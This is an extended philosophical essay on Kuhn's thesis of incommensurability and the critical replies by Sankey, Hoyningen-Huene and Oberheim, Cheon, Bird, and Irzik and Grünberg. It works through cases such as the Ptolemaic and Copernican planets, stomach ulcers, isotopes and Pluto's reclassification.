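Kuhn drew his strongest conclusions against realism in "Afterwords", which Sankey quotes at length. Kuhn claimed that Aristotle's statements about force and motion are "simply ineffable" in a modern lexicon, since the no-overlap principle keeps the necessary concepts out. He concluded that "no shared metric is available" for comparing Aristotle's assertions with modern ones, so nobody has a basis for calling either set closer to the truth. He also denied that truth is a relation between beliefs and a mind-independent world.

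Sankey first replies that words from two theories may refer to some of the same things even when no one can translate them. Both theories can then make true or false claims about those things, and one may make more true claims than the other. The kinds that the words refer to need only overlap, a point he credits to Michael Martin. Where the theories disagree about a particular prediction, scientists can sometimes settle the matter with a single test.

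The two astronomies' claims about what travels around what show how this works. The Ptolemaic astronomer says that seven bodies travel around the Earth, and is right only about the Moon. The Copernican says that six bodies travel around the Sun, and is right about all six. We can count these correct claims using the names of the bodies and the phrase "travels around", without using the word "planet" in either sense. The count is a crude measure, because anyone can raise it by splitting one claim into two, and Sankey does not supply a better one. But even a crude count is a basis for comparison, which Kuhn had said did not exist.

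Force and motion, Kuhn's own examples, are harder. Aristotle held that whatever moves is moved by something, and by "motion" he also meant growth and decay. A Newtonian can check the claim against a sliding block of ice and reject it for that case. Her theory of motion does not cover the growth of an oak, so she has no rival claim about it. She can therefore compare the two theories on the cases they share, where she has good reason to prefer her own. But she cannot treat Aristotle's general principle and one of Newton's laws as answers to the same question. Kuhn was right about that, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew.

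Sankey's second reply uses logicians' distinction between an object language, which people talk about, and a metalanguage, which they use to talk about it. A lexicon in Kuhn's sense is a small special vocabulary within a natural language such as English, so a part of English that belongs to neither theory can serve as the metalanguage for both. In it, a speaker can say that a Ptolemaic sentence is false and a Copernican sentence is true, and can judge, at least in principle, which theory is closer to the truth. She mentions the rival kind terms in quotation marks and never has to use them side by side.

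She can easily quote a sentence, but to call it true or false she has to know what would make it true. If she could state this only by translating the sentence, the metalanguage reply would fail, because Sankey has conceded that translation fails. She doesn't need a translation for "the planets travel around the Earth", because she can list the seven bodies and check each one. The list works because the names in it refer to the same bodies for everyone, so the metalanguage reply depends on the first reply.

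Without such a list, the metalanguage helps less. A modern writer can say in plain English that Aristotle's "there is no void" was trivially true and that a physicist's similar-looking sentence is false. Both verdicts are correct, but they do not show which of them knew more about empty space. Kuhn had made the same point in "Afterwords", writing that the truth values of Aristotelian assertions may have no bearing on those of similar Newtonian ones.

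Kuhn also argued that a lexicon, unlike a statement, cannot be true or false. In his view, it is a matter of convention, as word meanings are, and people can justify adopting one only on practical grounds.

Sankey agrees that word meanings are conventional but answers that nothing follows from this about truth. English speakers call a certain planet "Mars" by convention, but the planet has two moons whatever their conventions are. He adds that people use a lexicon to make factual claims about which kinds exist and what their members are like. Anyone who denies that such claims are true or false must believe there is no fact about how reality is structured, and Sankey points out that nothing so extreme follows from words being conventional.

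The Mars example is enough to rescue statements about particular bodies, but the further claim about which kinds exist needs more argument than he gives it here. Someone could accept that there are plain facts about where Mars goes and still think that there are several equally good ways to sort the bodies of the solar system, and that astronomers choose among them for convenience.

### Does Sankey assume what he has to prove?

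Paul Hoyningen-Huene, Eric Oberheim and Hanne Andersen made a different objection in a 1996 review of Sankey's book on incommensurability. They draw on Hoyningen-Huene's interpretation of Kuhn, which takes seriously the remark in *Structure* that scientists work in a different world after a revolution. Following Kant, Hoyningen-Huene distinguishes the world-in-itself, which never changes and nobody can know, from the phenomenal world, the world as it appears to a community. The phenomenal world arises from both the world-in-itself and the community's concepts, so it changes when the concepts change.

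If this is right, theories on either side of a revolution describe different phenomenal worlds, and Sankey may not simply assume that their words pick out the same mind-independent things. Oberheim and Hoyningen-Huene put the argument in steps in a 1997 paper, which Sankey quotes:

1. A theory of reference concerns the relation between words and the world, so it involves metaphysics as well as language.
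2. One can treat incommensurability as a problem about language alone only after settling what sort of objects words refer to.
3. Realists and their opponents disagree about precisely this.
4. So anyone who uses a causal theory of reference to dispose of incommensurability begs the question.

The reviewers suggested that there is a "meta-incommensurability" between the two parties. The parties use words such as "reality", "fact" and "reference" in different senses, and each finds the other's arguments circular.

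Sankey first plays down the difference in how he and his critics use the word "realism". He uses it for the doctrine that science approaches the truth about a mind-independent world, while they use it for the view that scientists have any access to such a world. He sees no deep obstacle here, since philosophers routinely handle such differences by saying what each side means.

He also argues that the charge of circularity applies to the incommensurability thesis itself. If the thesis rests on Kantian assumptions, it cannot challenge realists, who reject those assumptions. If it does not, nothing prevents the words of both theories from referring to mind-independent things, and his reply stands.

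Cheon (2014), in *Meta-incommensurability Revisited*, explains how Hoyningen-Huene and Oberheim tried to avoid this dilemma. They said that incommensurability is a historical fact, which people can establish without metaphysics, and that the Kantian picture best explains it. Sankey disputes that history contains such a fact. In his view, Kuhn misunderstood Aristotle's physics and then understood it, as people often do in conversation, and incommensurability was Kuhn's explanation of the experience. This is fair about Aristotle, but the Ptolemaic and Copernican lists of planets come closer to being a plain historical fact. Anyone can see that the two lists overlap without either containing the other. However, they don't favour a Kantian explanation over a realist one, because a realist can say that astronomers sorted the same bodies in two ways.

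Sankey's most ambitious answer is that the Kantian position is incoherent. To say that the world-in-itself is unknowable, one has to know at least that it exists. Hoyningen-Huene also needs it to act on scientists, because he explains anomalies, the results that don't fit a theory, by the "resistance" of the world-in-itself. But if the world-in-itself affects scientists, it is causally linked to their words, and a causal theory of reference needs little else. Sankey also asks where phenomenal worlds are. If they are made up of sensation and concepts, they seem to exist only in individual minds, and it is hard to see how a community could share one. A Kantian might answer that members share a phenomenal world as they share a language, by having learned the same similarities from the same teachers. Sankey replies that the teachers belong to the world-in-itself.

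Where these arguments fail to persuade, he falls back on common sense. Like Devitt, he holds that people have better reason to believe in an external world that they know about than to trust any philosophical theory that implies otherwise, so they may use realism as a premise. He does less to answer the charge of begging the question than to claim that he is entitled to beg it. This will satisfy readers who already accept realism, but it gives the Kantians no new reason to change their minds.

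### Where the two sides agree

The Kantians Oberheim and Hoyningen-Huene (2009), in *Reference, ontological replacement and Neo-Kantianism*, replied to Sankey that incommensurability had never implied that the content of theories cannot be compared. They accused him of confusing two sorts of reference. The statements that scientists use to test a theory refer to particular things, while the theory itself refers to kinds. In their view, the threat to realism comes from the kinds, because successive theories sort objects into mutually exclusive sets of kinds, which makes it hard to justify the claim that science gets ever closer to the truth.

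Sankey rejects their history for Feyerabend, who wrote that for incommensurable theories "comparison by content, or verisimilitude was of course out" (verisimilitude is closeness to the truth). Sankey largely accepts it for Kuhn, who allowed that scientists can compare theories through the vocabulary the theories share and, beyond that, by identifying what the old words referred to. So the two sides agree that Kuhn's late thesis allows comparison, but disagree over whether anything important is left of the thesis once that is granted.

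To work out how far the agreement goes, Cheon distinguishes strict from tolerant comparison. In a strict comparison, one pairs two theories' statements about the same kinds and judges each pair, so both theories must refer to those kinds. In a tolerant comparison, one looks at what the theories predict in particular situations, which requires only that some uses of their words pick out the same particular things. The Ptolemaic and Copernican theories of planets allow only a tolerant comparison. Cheon argues that both sides accept tolerant comparison and consider it sufficient for a rational choice between theories, and concludes that the charge of meta-incommensurability was exaggerated.

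According to Cheon, realists and Kantians still disagree about why uses of words from two theories overlap at all. A realist says they overlap because both theories deal with the same real kinds, which the older theory described badly. This explanation is simple, but it tends to produce history written from the winners' side, in which past scientists were really studying things they had never heard of. A Kantian says that the objects of each theory are partly a product of its concepts, but that some of these objects can still coincide, as one would expect when a new theory takes over the problems of an old one. This explanation is more charitable to past scientists but less tidy.

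Cheon then asks what happens if everyone stops relying on theories of reference. One reason to stop is that philosophers support these theories with intuitions that not everyone shares. Edouard Machery and colleagues tested such intuitions in an experiment published in 2004, using a story by Kripke. In the story, all John has heard about Gödel is that he proved a famous theorem, but a man named Schmidt proved it and Gödel stole the manuscript. The researchers asked whom John is talking about when he says "Gödel". Scores ranged from 0, for participants who always answered as the description theory predicts, to 2, for those who always answered as the causal theory predicts. Western participants averaged 1.13 and Chinese participants 0.63.

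We can tell that two astronomers are talking about the same light by watching where they point, without a theory of reference. But Cheon shows that the disagreement remains, because the parties differ over whether nature comes already divided into kinds. Realists like Sankey think it does, and Kantians think it does only within a phenomenal world. Cheon also describes a third position, John Dupré's "promiscuous realism", in which there is one world but many equally legitimate and objective ways of dividing it. A promiscuous realist can accept Sankey's arguments about Mars and the Moon and still agree with Kuhn that no single lexicon is the correct one.

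### What comparison needs

Sankey's replies to the "shared metric" argument depend almost entirely on both theories describing the same individual things. Kuhn's own thesis makes this dependence less of a weakness, because kinds can cross only if they have members in common. So wherever taxonomic incommensurability comes from crossing kinds, the two theories can agree or disagree about those common members, and a critic of Kuhn does not need a causal theory of reference to find them.

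Sankey seeks a more general guarantee. He claims that if two theories "are genuinely applied to the same domain", their words will always overlap in reference to some extent. The only exception he allows is when nothing that a theory postulates exists. But in the 1997 survey he had told Hoyningen-Huene that one can identify a common domain only by a common set of objects. On that view, the guarantee amounts to little more than the claim that theories about the same objects are about the same objects, and it doesn't establish which theories those are.

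The no-overlap principle does not cover the doubtful cases. Words for unobservable things may refer to nothing, or to no single thing, and philosophers such as Philip Kitcher and Hartry Field developed accounts of variable and partial reference to deal with them. Wang's Chinese physician and a Western doctor have no theoretical kinds in common, but they have the same patient. They can compare what their theories predict about his pain, but not the Chinese physician's claims about yin.

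A defender of Kuhn might object that kind terms exist to support expectations about new cases, and that a list of old members does not support any. But new cases are individuals too. When Herschel found Uranus, Ptolemaic astronomers, had any remained, would have expected it to circle the Earth, while Copernicans expected it to circle the Sun. Observation could decide between these expectations. If the expectations that go with a kind keep failing, that is evidence against sorting things that way. Kuhn would have called this a practical reason for changing the lexicon, while Sankey would call it evidence about which kinds exist. Which description is right depends on the dispute about nature's divisions, but astronomers would check their expectations the same way under either.

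Even so, theories can share individuals only if they agree to some extent about what counts as one, and Sterelny's schmat is a problem here too. Pointing at something does not settle whether one means the animal, its species or its stage of life, or whether one means a body of liquid or the particles that make it up. Two people who point at the same spot refer to the same thing only if they share some rough category for it, such as "animal", "liquid" or "light in the sky". In Kuhn's examples they always do, because on his late view incommensurability affects only a small part of the vocabulary, which does not include such everyday words. Sankey's argument that comparison survives therefore depends on Kuhn's claim that incommensurability is local, and it would not extend to theories that lacked even these common categories.

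## Bird, and Irzik and Grünberg: doubts about Kuhn's turn to language

Sankey accepts Kuhn's claim that translation fails but denies that much follows from it. The philosopher Alexander Bird raises a more basic doubt, about whether Kuhn should have focused on language at all. This doubt does not rest on the old complaint that nobody could compare incommensurable theories. In *Incommensurability and meaning*, Bird (2000) writes that incommensurability neither means non-comparability nor straightforwardly entails it.

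In 1962 Kuhn relied heavily on psychology. He used the ambiguous figures of Gestalt psychology, such as the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. He also used experiments by his Harvard colleagues Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who flashed playing cards at people and found that they often mistook a black four of hearts for an ordinary card. Bird (2012), in *What can cognitive science tell us about scientific revolutions?*, recalls that philosophers attacked the Gestalt comparison and ignored the experiments, because in the 1960s they did not expect laboratory results to support a philosophical conclusion. Kuhn did not develop this side of his work in print. Hoyningen-Huene (1998), in *On Thomas Kuhn's Philosophical Significance*, calls Kuhn's turn from a perceptual to a conceptual view of revolutions the most important change in his thought after *Structure*.

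Bird thinks Kuhn's turn to language was a badly timed mistake. In the 1970s and 1980s, many philosophers came to hold that what a word refers to depends partly on the world outside the speaker's head, and they became more open to psychology, while Kuhn was moving in the opposite direction. Bird thinks this explains why Kuhn, despite his fame, left so little that is distinctively Kuhnian.

Bird also doubts that the late work amounts to a new theory of revolutions. "Incommensurable" and "incommensurability" appear only nine times in the first edition of *Structure*, while "paradigm" appears hundreds of times. In a paper he wrote in 1981, Kuhn listed three marks of a revolution: several beliefs change together, the categories change, and a central model or analogy changes. He thought the change of analogy was probably the most consequential. Bird concludes that Kuhn at most changed what he counted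 as a revolution, and said nothing new about why revolutions happen or how they end.

In *Structure*, Kuhn used "paradigm" in a wide sense, for everything that a scientific community shares, and in a narrow sense, for the solved problems that its members treat as models. *Taxonomies, Networks, and Lexicons* argues that his late notion of a lexicon captures the wide sense. That would make Kuhn's work more continuous than Bird allows, but Bird wants to save the narrow sense.

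### How much of a theory goes into a word

A change of theory changes a word's meaning only if the part of the theory that changed helped to determine that meaning. A Ptolemaic astronomer believed that planets wander among the stars, that they circle the Earth and that there are seven of them. If all of this belonged to the meaning of "planet", Herschel would have changed the meaning merely by finding Uranus. If only the wandering belonged to it, neither Herschel nor Copernicus changed it. Kuhn needs the meaning to include circling the Earth but not the number seven.

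Hanne Andersen, Peter Barker and Xiang Chen make no such cut, and have tried to give Kuhn's late account a psychological basis. They borrow the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's idea of a frame, which lists the attributes of a kind and the values each can take. In a simple frame for "bird", the beak is round or pointed and the feet are webbed or clawed. Water birds have round beaks and webbed feet, and land birds have pointed beaks and clawed feet. Then someone finds the South American screamer, which has webbed feet and a pointed beak. It belongs in both groups, which the no-overlap principle forbids, so ornithologists add further attributes, such as plumage, and end up with three groups.

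This works well for birds. But Andersen, Barker and Chen also hold that there is no distinction between the features that define a kind and those its members merely happen to have. If they are right, every belief about a kind is part of its concept.

Bird argues that much of what people associate with a concept is no part of it. Frames grew out of work by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people treat some members of a kind as more typical than others. They regard a sparrow as a more typical bird than a chicken, for instance. One explanation is that the concept of a bird is a prototype, a weighted list of features such as flying, singing and being small, and that people classify an animal by how well it matches. Bird lists several difficulties for this theory:

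- A typical pet is furry and a typical fish is brown and lives in the sea, but a typical pet fish is small and gold and lives in a bowl. Nobody could build the prototype of the compound out of the prototypes of its parts.
- The footballer Fernando Torres was a prototype of a footballer, but he was no part of the concept. Otherwise the concept would change whenever a star retired.
- Someone may know that ruthenium and rhodium are different metals without knowing anything that tells them apart. He has two concepts but only one prototype.

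If ruthenium and rhodium are different concepts for this man, something other than his beliefs must make them different, presumably the way each is connected to the metal itself. When he learns more about ruthenium, he adds beliefs to a concept he already had. Typical features would then help us apply a concept quickly. Bird admits that it is largely an empirical question whether prototype theorists can meet these objections, and whether they also refute the frame account.

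One reply is that Kuhn had good reason to avoid extreme versions of this view, on which the meaning of a word is simply what it refers to. If the meaning of "water" depends on a composition that nobody knew in 1750, then nobody in 1750 knew what they meant by "water", and we may not know what we mean by some of our own words. This is a serious objection to the extreme version, but Bird needs only the milder claim that most beliefs about ruthenium lie outside the concept. On that claim, a speaker can be wrong about a lot and still know well enough what she is talking about.

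Kuhn can accept that milder claim too. His two birdwatchers identify swans by different features and still share the kind. The ruthenium case is a problem for those who make every belief part of a term's meaning, which Kuhn did not do. But he never said which beliefs are part of the meaning, so his account is incomplete.

### Revolutions that leave the kinds alone

Andersen, Barker and Chen claim that revisions of taxonomy are the distinguishing feature of scientific revolutions, and that anomalies are things that break the rules of a classification. Bird answers with a historical case. Newton's successors could not at first make his theory fit the motion of the Moon, and in the 1740s some of them considered adding a term to the law of gravity, until Alexis Clairaut removed the discrepancy by correcting some approximations. The anomaly was a mismatch between the calculated and observed motion,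 not a body that belonged in two categories, and changing the law to fix it would have left the taxonomy unchanged.

Galen's physiology is a clearer example. Galen taught that the liver makes the blood in the veins and that the rest of the body absorbs it. In the seventeenth century William Harvey estimated how much blood the heart pumps, about 250 kilograms a day on Bird's figure, and no liver could make that much. Harvey concluded that the blood circulates. Bird's view is that Galen's theory implied something false, and that the revolution can hardly be described as a change of classification.

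His other examples include the discovery of DNA's structure, which gave rise to whole new sciences and added categories without disturbing the old ones, and Einstein's theories of relativity, which he thinks have little to do with taxonomy. His view of relativity agrees with the doubt raised earlier about Wang's simultaneity example, that relations between events are not kinds.

A defender might say that these were not true Kuhnian revolutions, but Bird cites *Structure*, where Kuhn said that one can find the same characteristics in many smaller episodes. By the 1990s, however, Kuhn was proposing a different definition of revolution, under which he could exclude the DNA case. That definition would also leave out some of the largest changes in the history of science. A defender might instead make every case fit by counting the beliefs that connect categories as part of the taxonomy. Bird objects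 that "too much counts as conceptual change" on this plan, since any change of belief would qualify. This is the closest he comes to the triviality charge, and he directs it at a possible defence of Andersen, Barker and Chen, not at Kuhn. A defender of Kuhn can use Bird's examples to answer that charge, because they are major changes of belief in which no kinds seem to cross.

Stomach ulcers are the most instructive example. For decades doctors blamed excess acid, which they attributed to stress, among other things. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, causes most ulcers (90 per cent, by Bird's figure). Bird says that ulcers moved from one category, "stress-induced", to another, "bacterial infection", while the categories themselves did not change.

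Whether Bird is right depends on what the meanings of the words include. The diseases that a doctor in 1970 would have called stress-induced and the diseases now classed as bacterial infections form two lists that cross, as the two lists of planets do, because both include ulcers and neither contains the other. Bird can say that nothing crossed only because he takes "stress-induced" to mean "caused by stress", whatever doctors believed about ulcers. That reading seems right. But someone could likewise take "planet" to mean whatever wanders among the stars, or whatever circles the Earth, and say that Copernicus merely corrected a list. Kuhn needs a reason why the list, or the expectations behind it, is part of the meaning of "planet" but not of "stress-induced".

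### Trained habits in place of meanings

Bird wants to keep the phenomenon Kuhn noticed and explain it without a theory of meaning. *Incommensurability naturalized* (Bird 2008) locates incommensurability between people, or groups, with different cognitive habits. The full account in his 2012 paper begins with what Kuhn called exemplars, the solved problems that a scientific community uses as models.

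Physics students often report that they have understood a chapter perfectly but cannot do the problems at the end. They get past this when they see a new problem as like one they have already solved. Kuhn thought great scientists work the same way. Galileo learned to see a ball rolling down one slope and up another as like a pendulum. Christiaan Huygens then used Galileo's pendulum as a model for a heavy swinging body, and Daniel Bernoulli used Huygens's solution as a model for water flowing out of a tank.

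Bird collects several kinds of evidence that people think like this. Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser found in 1981 that experts group physics problems by the principle needed to solve them, whereas beginners group them by the sort of object in the problem. So training changes which problems look alike. Psychologists who watched scientists at work found them reasoning by analogy all the time. Engineers have built programs that solve a new problem by finding the most similar old one, a method called case-based reasoning. The philosopher Thomas Nickles, who connected this method with Kuhn's exemplars, noted two differences. The programs also store failed analogies, which can be instructive, and exemplars change with use, so the ones in today's mechanics textbooks are not Newton's.

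With practice, such a connection becomes what Bird calls "quasi-intuitive", meaning that a trained person makes the inference without noticing that it is one. An Aristotelian passes from "this is moving" to "something is causing its motion", while a Newtonian passes only from "this has changed its motion" to "something is causing the change". Aristotle leaves out steps that seemed too obvious to spell out, so his text looks to a Newtonian like a string of non sequiturs. Bird conjectures that something like this happened to Kuhn in the 1940s, and that Kuhn came to admire Aristotle once he had picked up Aristotelian habits of inference. Bird also thinks this explains why older scientists, and those at the centre of a field, find a revolution hardest, since they cannot easily give up a connection they do not know they are making.

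The evidence supports the early steps of this account better than the last one. Chi and her colleagues showed that training changes what people see as similar. They did not test whether experts trained on rival exemplars misunderstand each other, which is what Bird's thesis is about. The success of case-based programs shows that case-based reasoning can solve problems, but Bird counts it only as indirect evidence and says his proposals need further empirical confirmation.

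His illustration raises another problem. Marshall's wife overheard doctors at an American conference asking how anyone could have put such "rubbish" on the programme. Bird takes this for a symptom of incommensurability, and plausibly explains it by the way the stress theory had shaped everything these doctors did. But they understood what Marshall was claiming. Both sides used "bacterium", "ulcer" and "cause" for the same things and treated his claim as true or false. The doctors thought it false and silly. Because Bird's explanation covers these doctors as well as Kuhn's struggle to understand Aristotle, it doesn't distinguish failing to understand a claim from refusing to take it seriously.

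Differences of habit are also very common. A physics teacher and her first-year students have different quasi-intuitive connections, as do two surgeons who trained at different hospitals. Bird's incommensurability therefore comes in degrees and has no natural lower limit. This makes it more open to the charge of triviality than Kuhn's version, which at least offers a test, namely whether kinds in the two taxonomies cross.

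Still, the two accounts are closer than Bird's polemic makes them seem. When a Ptolemaic astronomer hears that something is a planet, he expects it to circle the Earth. Kuhn called this an expectation attached to a kind term, and Bird would call it a quasi-intuitive connection. They describe the same behaviour but disagree about whether the expectation is part of the word's meaning.

Hoyningen-Huene (2008), in *Commentary on Bird's Paper*, welcomed Bird's reading of Kuhn as the first fully worked-out alternative to his own Kantian one, which Sankey attacked. He saw in it an "exciting new possibility" of reconciling the two over Kuhn's remark that scientists live in a different world after a revolution. The reconciliation might start from Kuhn's claim in 1974 that the same stimuli present members of different communities with different data. If trained habits turn stimuli into data, the community's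 training has the role that Hoyningen-Huene gave to its concepts, and psychologists can study it. A disagreement would remain about the stimuli, because psychologists have to treat light and retinas as things they know about, while a Kantian says that nobody knows the world as it is in itself.

### Carnap got there first

Bird traces Kuhn's views on meaning back to the logical positivists, whose movement many people think *Structure* destroyed. According to McDowell, Bird argues that Kuhn reached the semantic version of incommensurability by rejecting one of two conditions the positivists had placed on the meaning of a theoretical term. Irzik and Grünberg (2012), in *Carnap e Kuhn*, a Portuguese translation of a 1995 paper, find a much closer kinship between Kuhn and one positivist, Rudolf Carnap.

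Carnap was an editor of the series in which *Structure* first appeared. In *Appropriating Kuhn's Philosophical Legacy*, Ibarra and Mormann quote a letter in which Carnap told Kuhn he liked his emphasis on the "new conceptual frameworks which are proposed in revolutions in science". Kuhn did not know Carnap's work well. In *… I probably would never have written Structure*, Creath quotes an interview from the last year of Kuhn's life, in which Kuhn called Irzik and Grünberg's paper "a very good article" and admitted he was embarrassed that he had not known what Carnap had written.

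A linguistic framework, in Carnap's sense, is a set of rules for a language. The rules determine which strings of words are sentences, which sentences follow from which, what the words refer to and how their meanings depend on one another. Questions asked inside a framework have answers that evidence can support. Asking whether the framework itself is correct makes no sense, except as a proposal to adopt it. Carnap thought people should decide such proposals by asking which language is simpler, more efficient or more fruitful.

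Much of Kuhn's late work has a counterpart in Carnap. Carnap distinguished changing the language, a radical step that sometimes amounts to a revolution, from changing one's mind about a sentence, which happens every minute. He held that a sentence may express something in one language and nothing in another, so one must specify the language before asking whether the sentence is true. In 1936 he held that statements about wave functions cannot be translated into classical physics, and that the concept of a wave function cannot be added to classical physics because it presupposes a different form of language. This is close to Kuhn's claim half a century later that some kind terms cannot be added to another lexicon.

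Carnap gave no reason of Kuhn's sort, however. "Wave function" does not cross any classical kind. Irzik and Grünberg derive Carnap's untranslatability from his view that the basic laws of a theory help to give its theoretical words their meaning. Carnap had a precise way of saying how much they contribute. Let TC be the whole theory, that is, its laws together with the rules that connect its words to observation. Let R be the statement that there are some things, whatever one calls them, that behave as TC describes. Then

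TC = R and (if R, then TC)

Suppose the whole theory is "electrons are the things in this wire that deflect the compass needle". Then R is "there are things in this wire that deflect the compass needle", which could be false, so R contains the theory's factual content. The conditional, "if there are such things, electrons are those things", makes no prediction about the wire and only fixes what "electron" means.

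This divides fact from meaning cleanly, but it puts the entire theory into the conditional. If physicists change any law, or even add a new way of measuring something, they get a new conditional and so, strictly, a new meaning. Carnap himself remarked that nineteenth-century physicists constantly added measuring procedures while the basic laws stayed the same, and he did not think of this as a revolution. So by his formula, meanings change far more often than he thought languages did. Irzik and Grünberg say that a change of postulates necessarily makes translation without residue impossible. But a new meaning can sometimes be translated, as Sankey's example of swapping "cat" and "dog" showed. Kuhn's late thesis also requires crossing kinds, which the comparison with Carnap overlooks.

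Irzik and Grünberg compare Kuhn with Carnap to raise Carnap's standing, not to show that Kuhn's thesis is trivial, and they credit Kuhn with a richer account of how science works. A critic could still use the comparison to argue that the thesis is trivial, because if it were no more than Carnap's, any change in a theory's basic laws would produce incommensurability.

Carnap has something like the no-overlap principle. His meaning rules for "red" include that red is a colour and that nothing red all over is green, so "red" falls under one kind and excludes other colours. Carnap lets whoever constructs a language include or omit such rules, whereas Kuhn made the principle a condition on the kind terms of every lexicon. Kuhn's claim is stronger and more open to counterexamples, since mammals and carnivores overlap although neither kind includes the other.

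Irzik and Grünberg find nothing in Carnap that corresponds to exemplars. Carnap linked theory to observation by explicit rules, whereas Kuhn thought scientists learn the link by working through examples. Bird considers exemplars the most original idea in *Structure*. So critics with quite different sympathies agree that exemplars were new in Kuhn's work, rather than Kuhn's thesis about translation.

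*Carnap and Kuhn on linguistic frameworks and scientific revolutions* reports that Oliveira and Psillos do not accept the kinship, because they see no place in Carnap's philosophy for Kuhn's incommensurability or holism. Much depends on whether Carnap thought that observation words keep their meaning when theories change, since rival theorists would then always have a shared vocabulary. Irzik and Grünberg argue that he did not think this. He held that physical laws allow one to restate "a note of such a pitch" as a statement about vibrations with the same meaning, so the laws help to determine what the observation report means.

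### Is a new lexicon only a choice?

Kuhn believed that one deep difference separated him from Carnap, which was that Carnap considered changing languages merely pragmatic, while he thought it had cognitive significance, meaning that it mattered to knowledge. Irzik and Grünberg reply that Kuhn used "cognitive significance" in several senses. Kuhn and Carnap both denied that a language is true, false or probable, and both thought that people can justify adopting one only on practical grounds. Kuhn called his own grounds (accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness) cognitive because he thought they define what science is. Irzik and Grünberg regard that disagreement as largely verbal.

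They find a real difference between Kuhn and Carnap in Kuhn's claim that a lexicon makes experience of the world possible. Carnap held that a language determines what words mean and which truths one can state, and he never said that it shapes the objects of experience. But they suggest that one could restate much of what Kuhn says about experience as claims about meaning.

Irzik and Grünberg returned to this side of Kuhn in 1998, arguing that his turn to language is best understood in light of a Whorfian conception of language combined with Kantian themes. Benjamin Lee Whorf, an American linguist, held that the Hopi language conceals a metaphysics different from both the everyday European view of space and time and the theory of relativity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Whorfianism* describes the famous claim in this tradition as connecting variation among languages with differences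 in thinking. Mayoral de Lucas (2017), in *Phenomenal Worlds and Scientific Lexicons*, also finds a linguistic relativism in Kuhn.

Irzik and Grünberg think this background allowed Kuhn to refine and unify what he had said before. Their view is understandable, because Kuhn had never had a single explanation for the differences over problems, perception and meaning that he grouped together in 1962. If people need a lexicon to pose a problem, have an experience or describe what they observe, a change of lexicon explains all three differences.

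Irzik and Grünberg also said that Kuhn's turn to language created difficulties for him, and at least one is plain from his own examples. Naturalists had to change their classification because they could see the platypus's bill and fur and knew that it did not fit. If their lexicon had fixed what they could experience, they should have had trouble noticing the misfit. Kuhn can answer that the words for bills and fur lay outside the part of the lexicon that had to change. But then the naturalists' experience depends on a part of the lexicon that both sides share, and little remains of the idea that they live in different worlds.

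Kuhn also took Carnap to think that people could state and investigate any piece of scientific knowledge in either of two languages, even if some sentences of one had no translation in the other. Irzik and Grünberg think that this misreads Carnap, whose untranslatability covers scientific statements too. They guess that Kuhn got the idea from the philosopher Michael Friedman, who interpreted Carnap as seeking a neutral position from which to survey all possible languages. Against that interpretation they use an argument from other Carnap scholars. To assess theories in different languages, one needs a further language in which to describe them, and results by the logician Kurt Gödel show that it must have stronger mathematics than the languages it describes. But Carnap let everyone choose their own mathematics, so there are several such languages, and none offers a neutral position because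 which of them is suitable depends partly on the scientific theory one already accepts.

The argument concerns formal languages that describe other languages in full, so it doesn't affect Sankey's use of everyday English. We can count how many of the bodies on Ptolemy's list circle the Earth without relying on Gödel. The argument is a problem, though, for anyone who hopes to rank whole lexicons from a standpoint outside all of them.

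Even on Carnap's terms, "only a choice" overstates scientists' freedom. He granted that it is a matter of fact whether one language is simpler or more efficient than another, and that experience can show it. He denied only that this makes the better language true. His picture of people who write down the rules of a language and then adopt it also fits a logician designing a notation better than an astronomer in 1600. That astronomer had learned "planet" from his teachers by looking at the sky. To use the Copernican word, he had to retrain himself on new examples while the old expectations kept coming to mind. Bird's psychology is a better guide to this process than Carnap's rules.

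## Does every conceptual revision count?

The tree test can be used to judge the triviality charge. A revision counts as taxonomic incommensurability only if some kind in the old lexicon partly overlaps some kind in the new one, with neither containing the other.

The verdicts depend on what one takes a kind's members to be. They should be whatever falls under the word by the speakers' own rules, whether or not the speakers have found it yet. If the kind "planet" in 1780 included only the six planets astronomers had listed, it would cross the later kind "giant planet", which covers Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune. Both would include Jupiter, but only the older kind would include Mars and only the later one would include Uranus. Yet nobody in 1780 had excluded Uranus, which met the astronomers' own standard for a planet before anyone recognised it as one.

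This also settles the case of stomach ulcers. Doctors called a disease "stress-induced" if stress caused it, and anyone who applied that rule after learning about the bacterium would have stopped calling ulcers stress-induced. The doctors corrected a mistake about ulcers without changing the kind "stress-induced disease".

### Four revisions

The discovery of Uranus does not count because, by the astronomers' own rules, "planet" had the same members before and after, but the discovery was a small change.

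Isotopes are a better case. Nineteenth-century chemists, following John Dalton, mostly believed that all atoms of an element weigh the same. In 1913 Frederick Soddy introduced the word "isotopes" for atoms that differ in weight but behave alike chemically. Chlorine, for example, is a mixture of atoms with weights of about 35 and 37. Chemists gave up a century-old belief and gained many new kinds, but every atom of chlorine-35 is an atom of chlorine. Even ionium, an isotope that radiochemists had listed as a separate element, was reclassified as an isotope of thorium. The revision was serious, but it does not count as taxonomic incommensurability because the new kinds fit inside the old ones.

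Copernicus's reclassification does count, since the two lists of planets cross.

The fourth case is Pluto. Until August 2006 astronomers had no agreed definition of "planet", but by settled usage there were nine, including Pluto but not Ceres, the largest asteroid. That month the International Astronomical Union (IAU), which oversees the naming of celestial bodies, voted on a definition. The IAU (2006) announced that a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Under the resolution, a "dwarf planet" has the first two features but has not cleared its neighbourhood and is not a satellite. The IAU named eight planets, leaving out Pluto. The American Astronomical Society's Division for Planetary Sciences noted that Ceres had moved up to dwarf planet.

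The old kind "planet" and the new kind "dwarf planet" overlap, but neither contains the other. Both include Pluto, but only the first includes Mars and only the second includes Ceres. If Pluto had been the only dwarf planet, the new kind would have fitted inside the old one.

Eight days before the vote, the IAU had published a very different draft with twelve planets: the present eight, Ceres, and three "plutons" (Pluto, its moon Charon, and the body now called Eris). No planet would have lost its status under this draft, but it too would have counted as taxonomic incommensurability, because "pluton" and the old "planet" overlap without either containing the other. Both include Pluto, but only "planet" includes Mars, and only "pluton" includes Charon, which astronomers had always classed as a moon.

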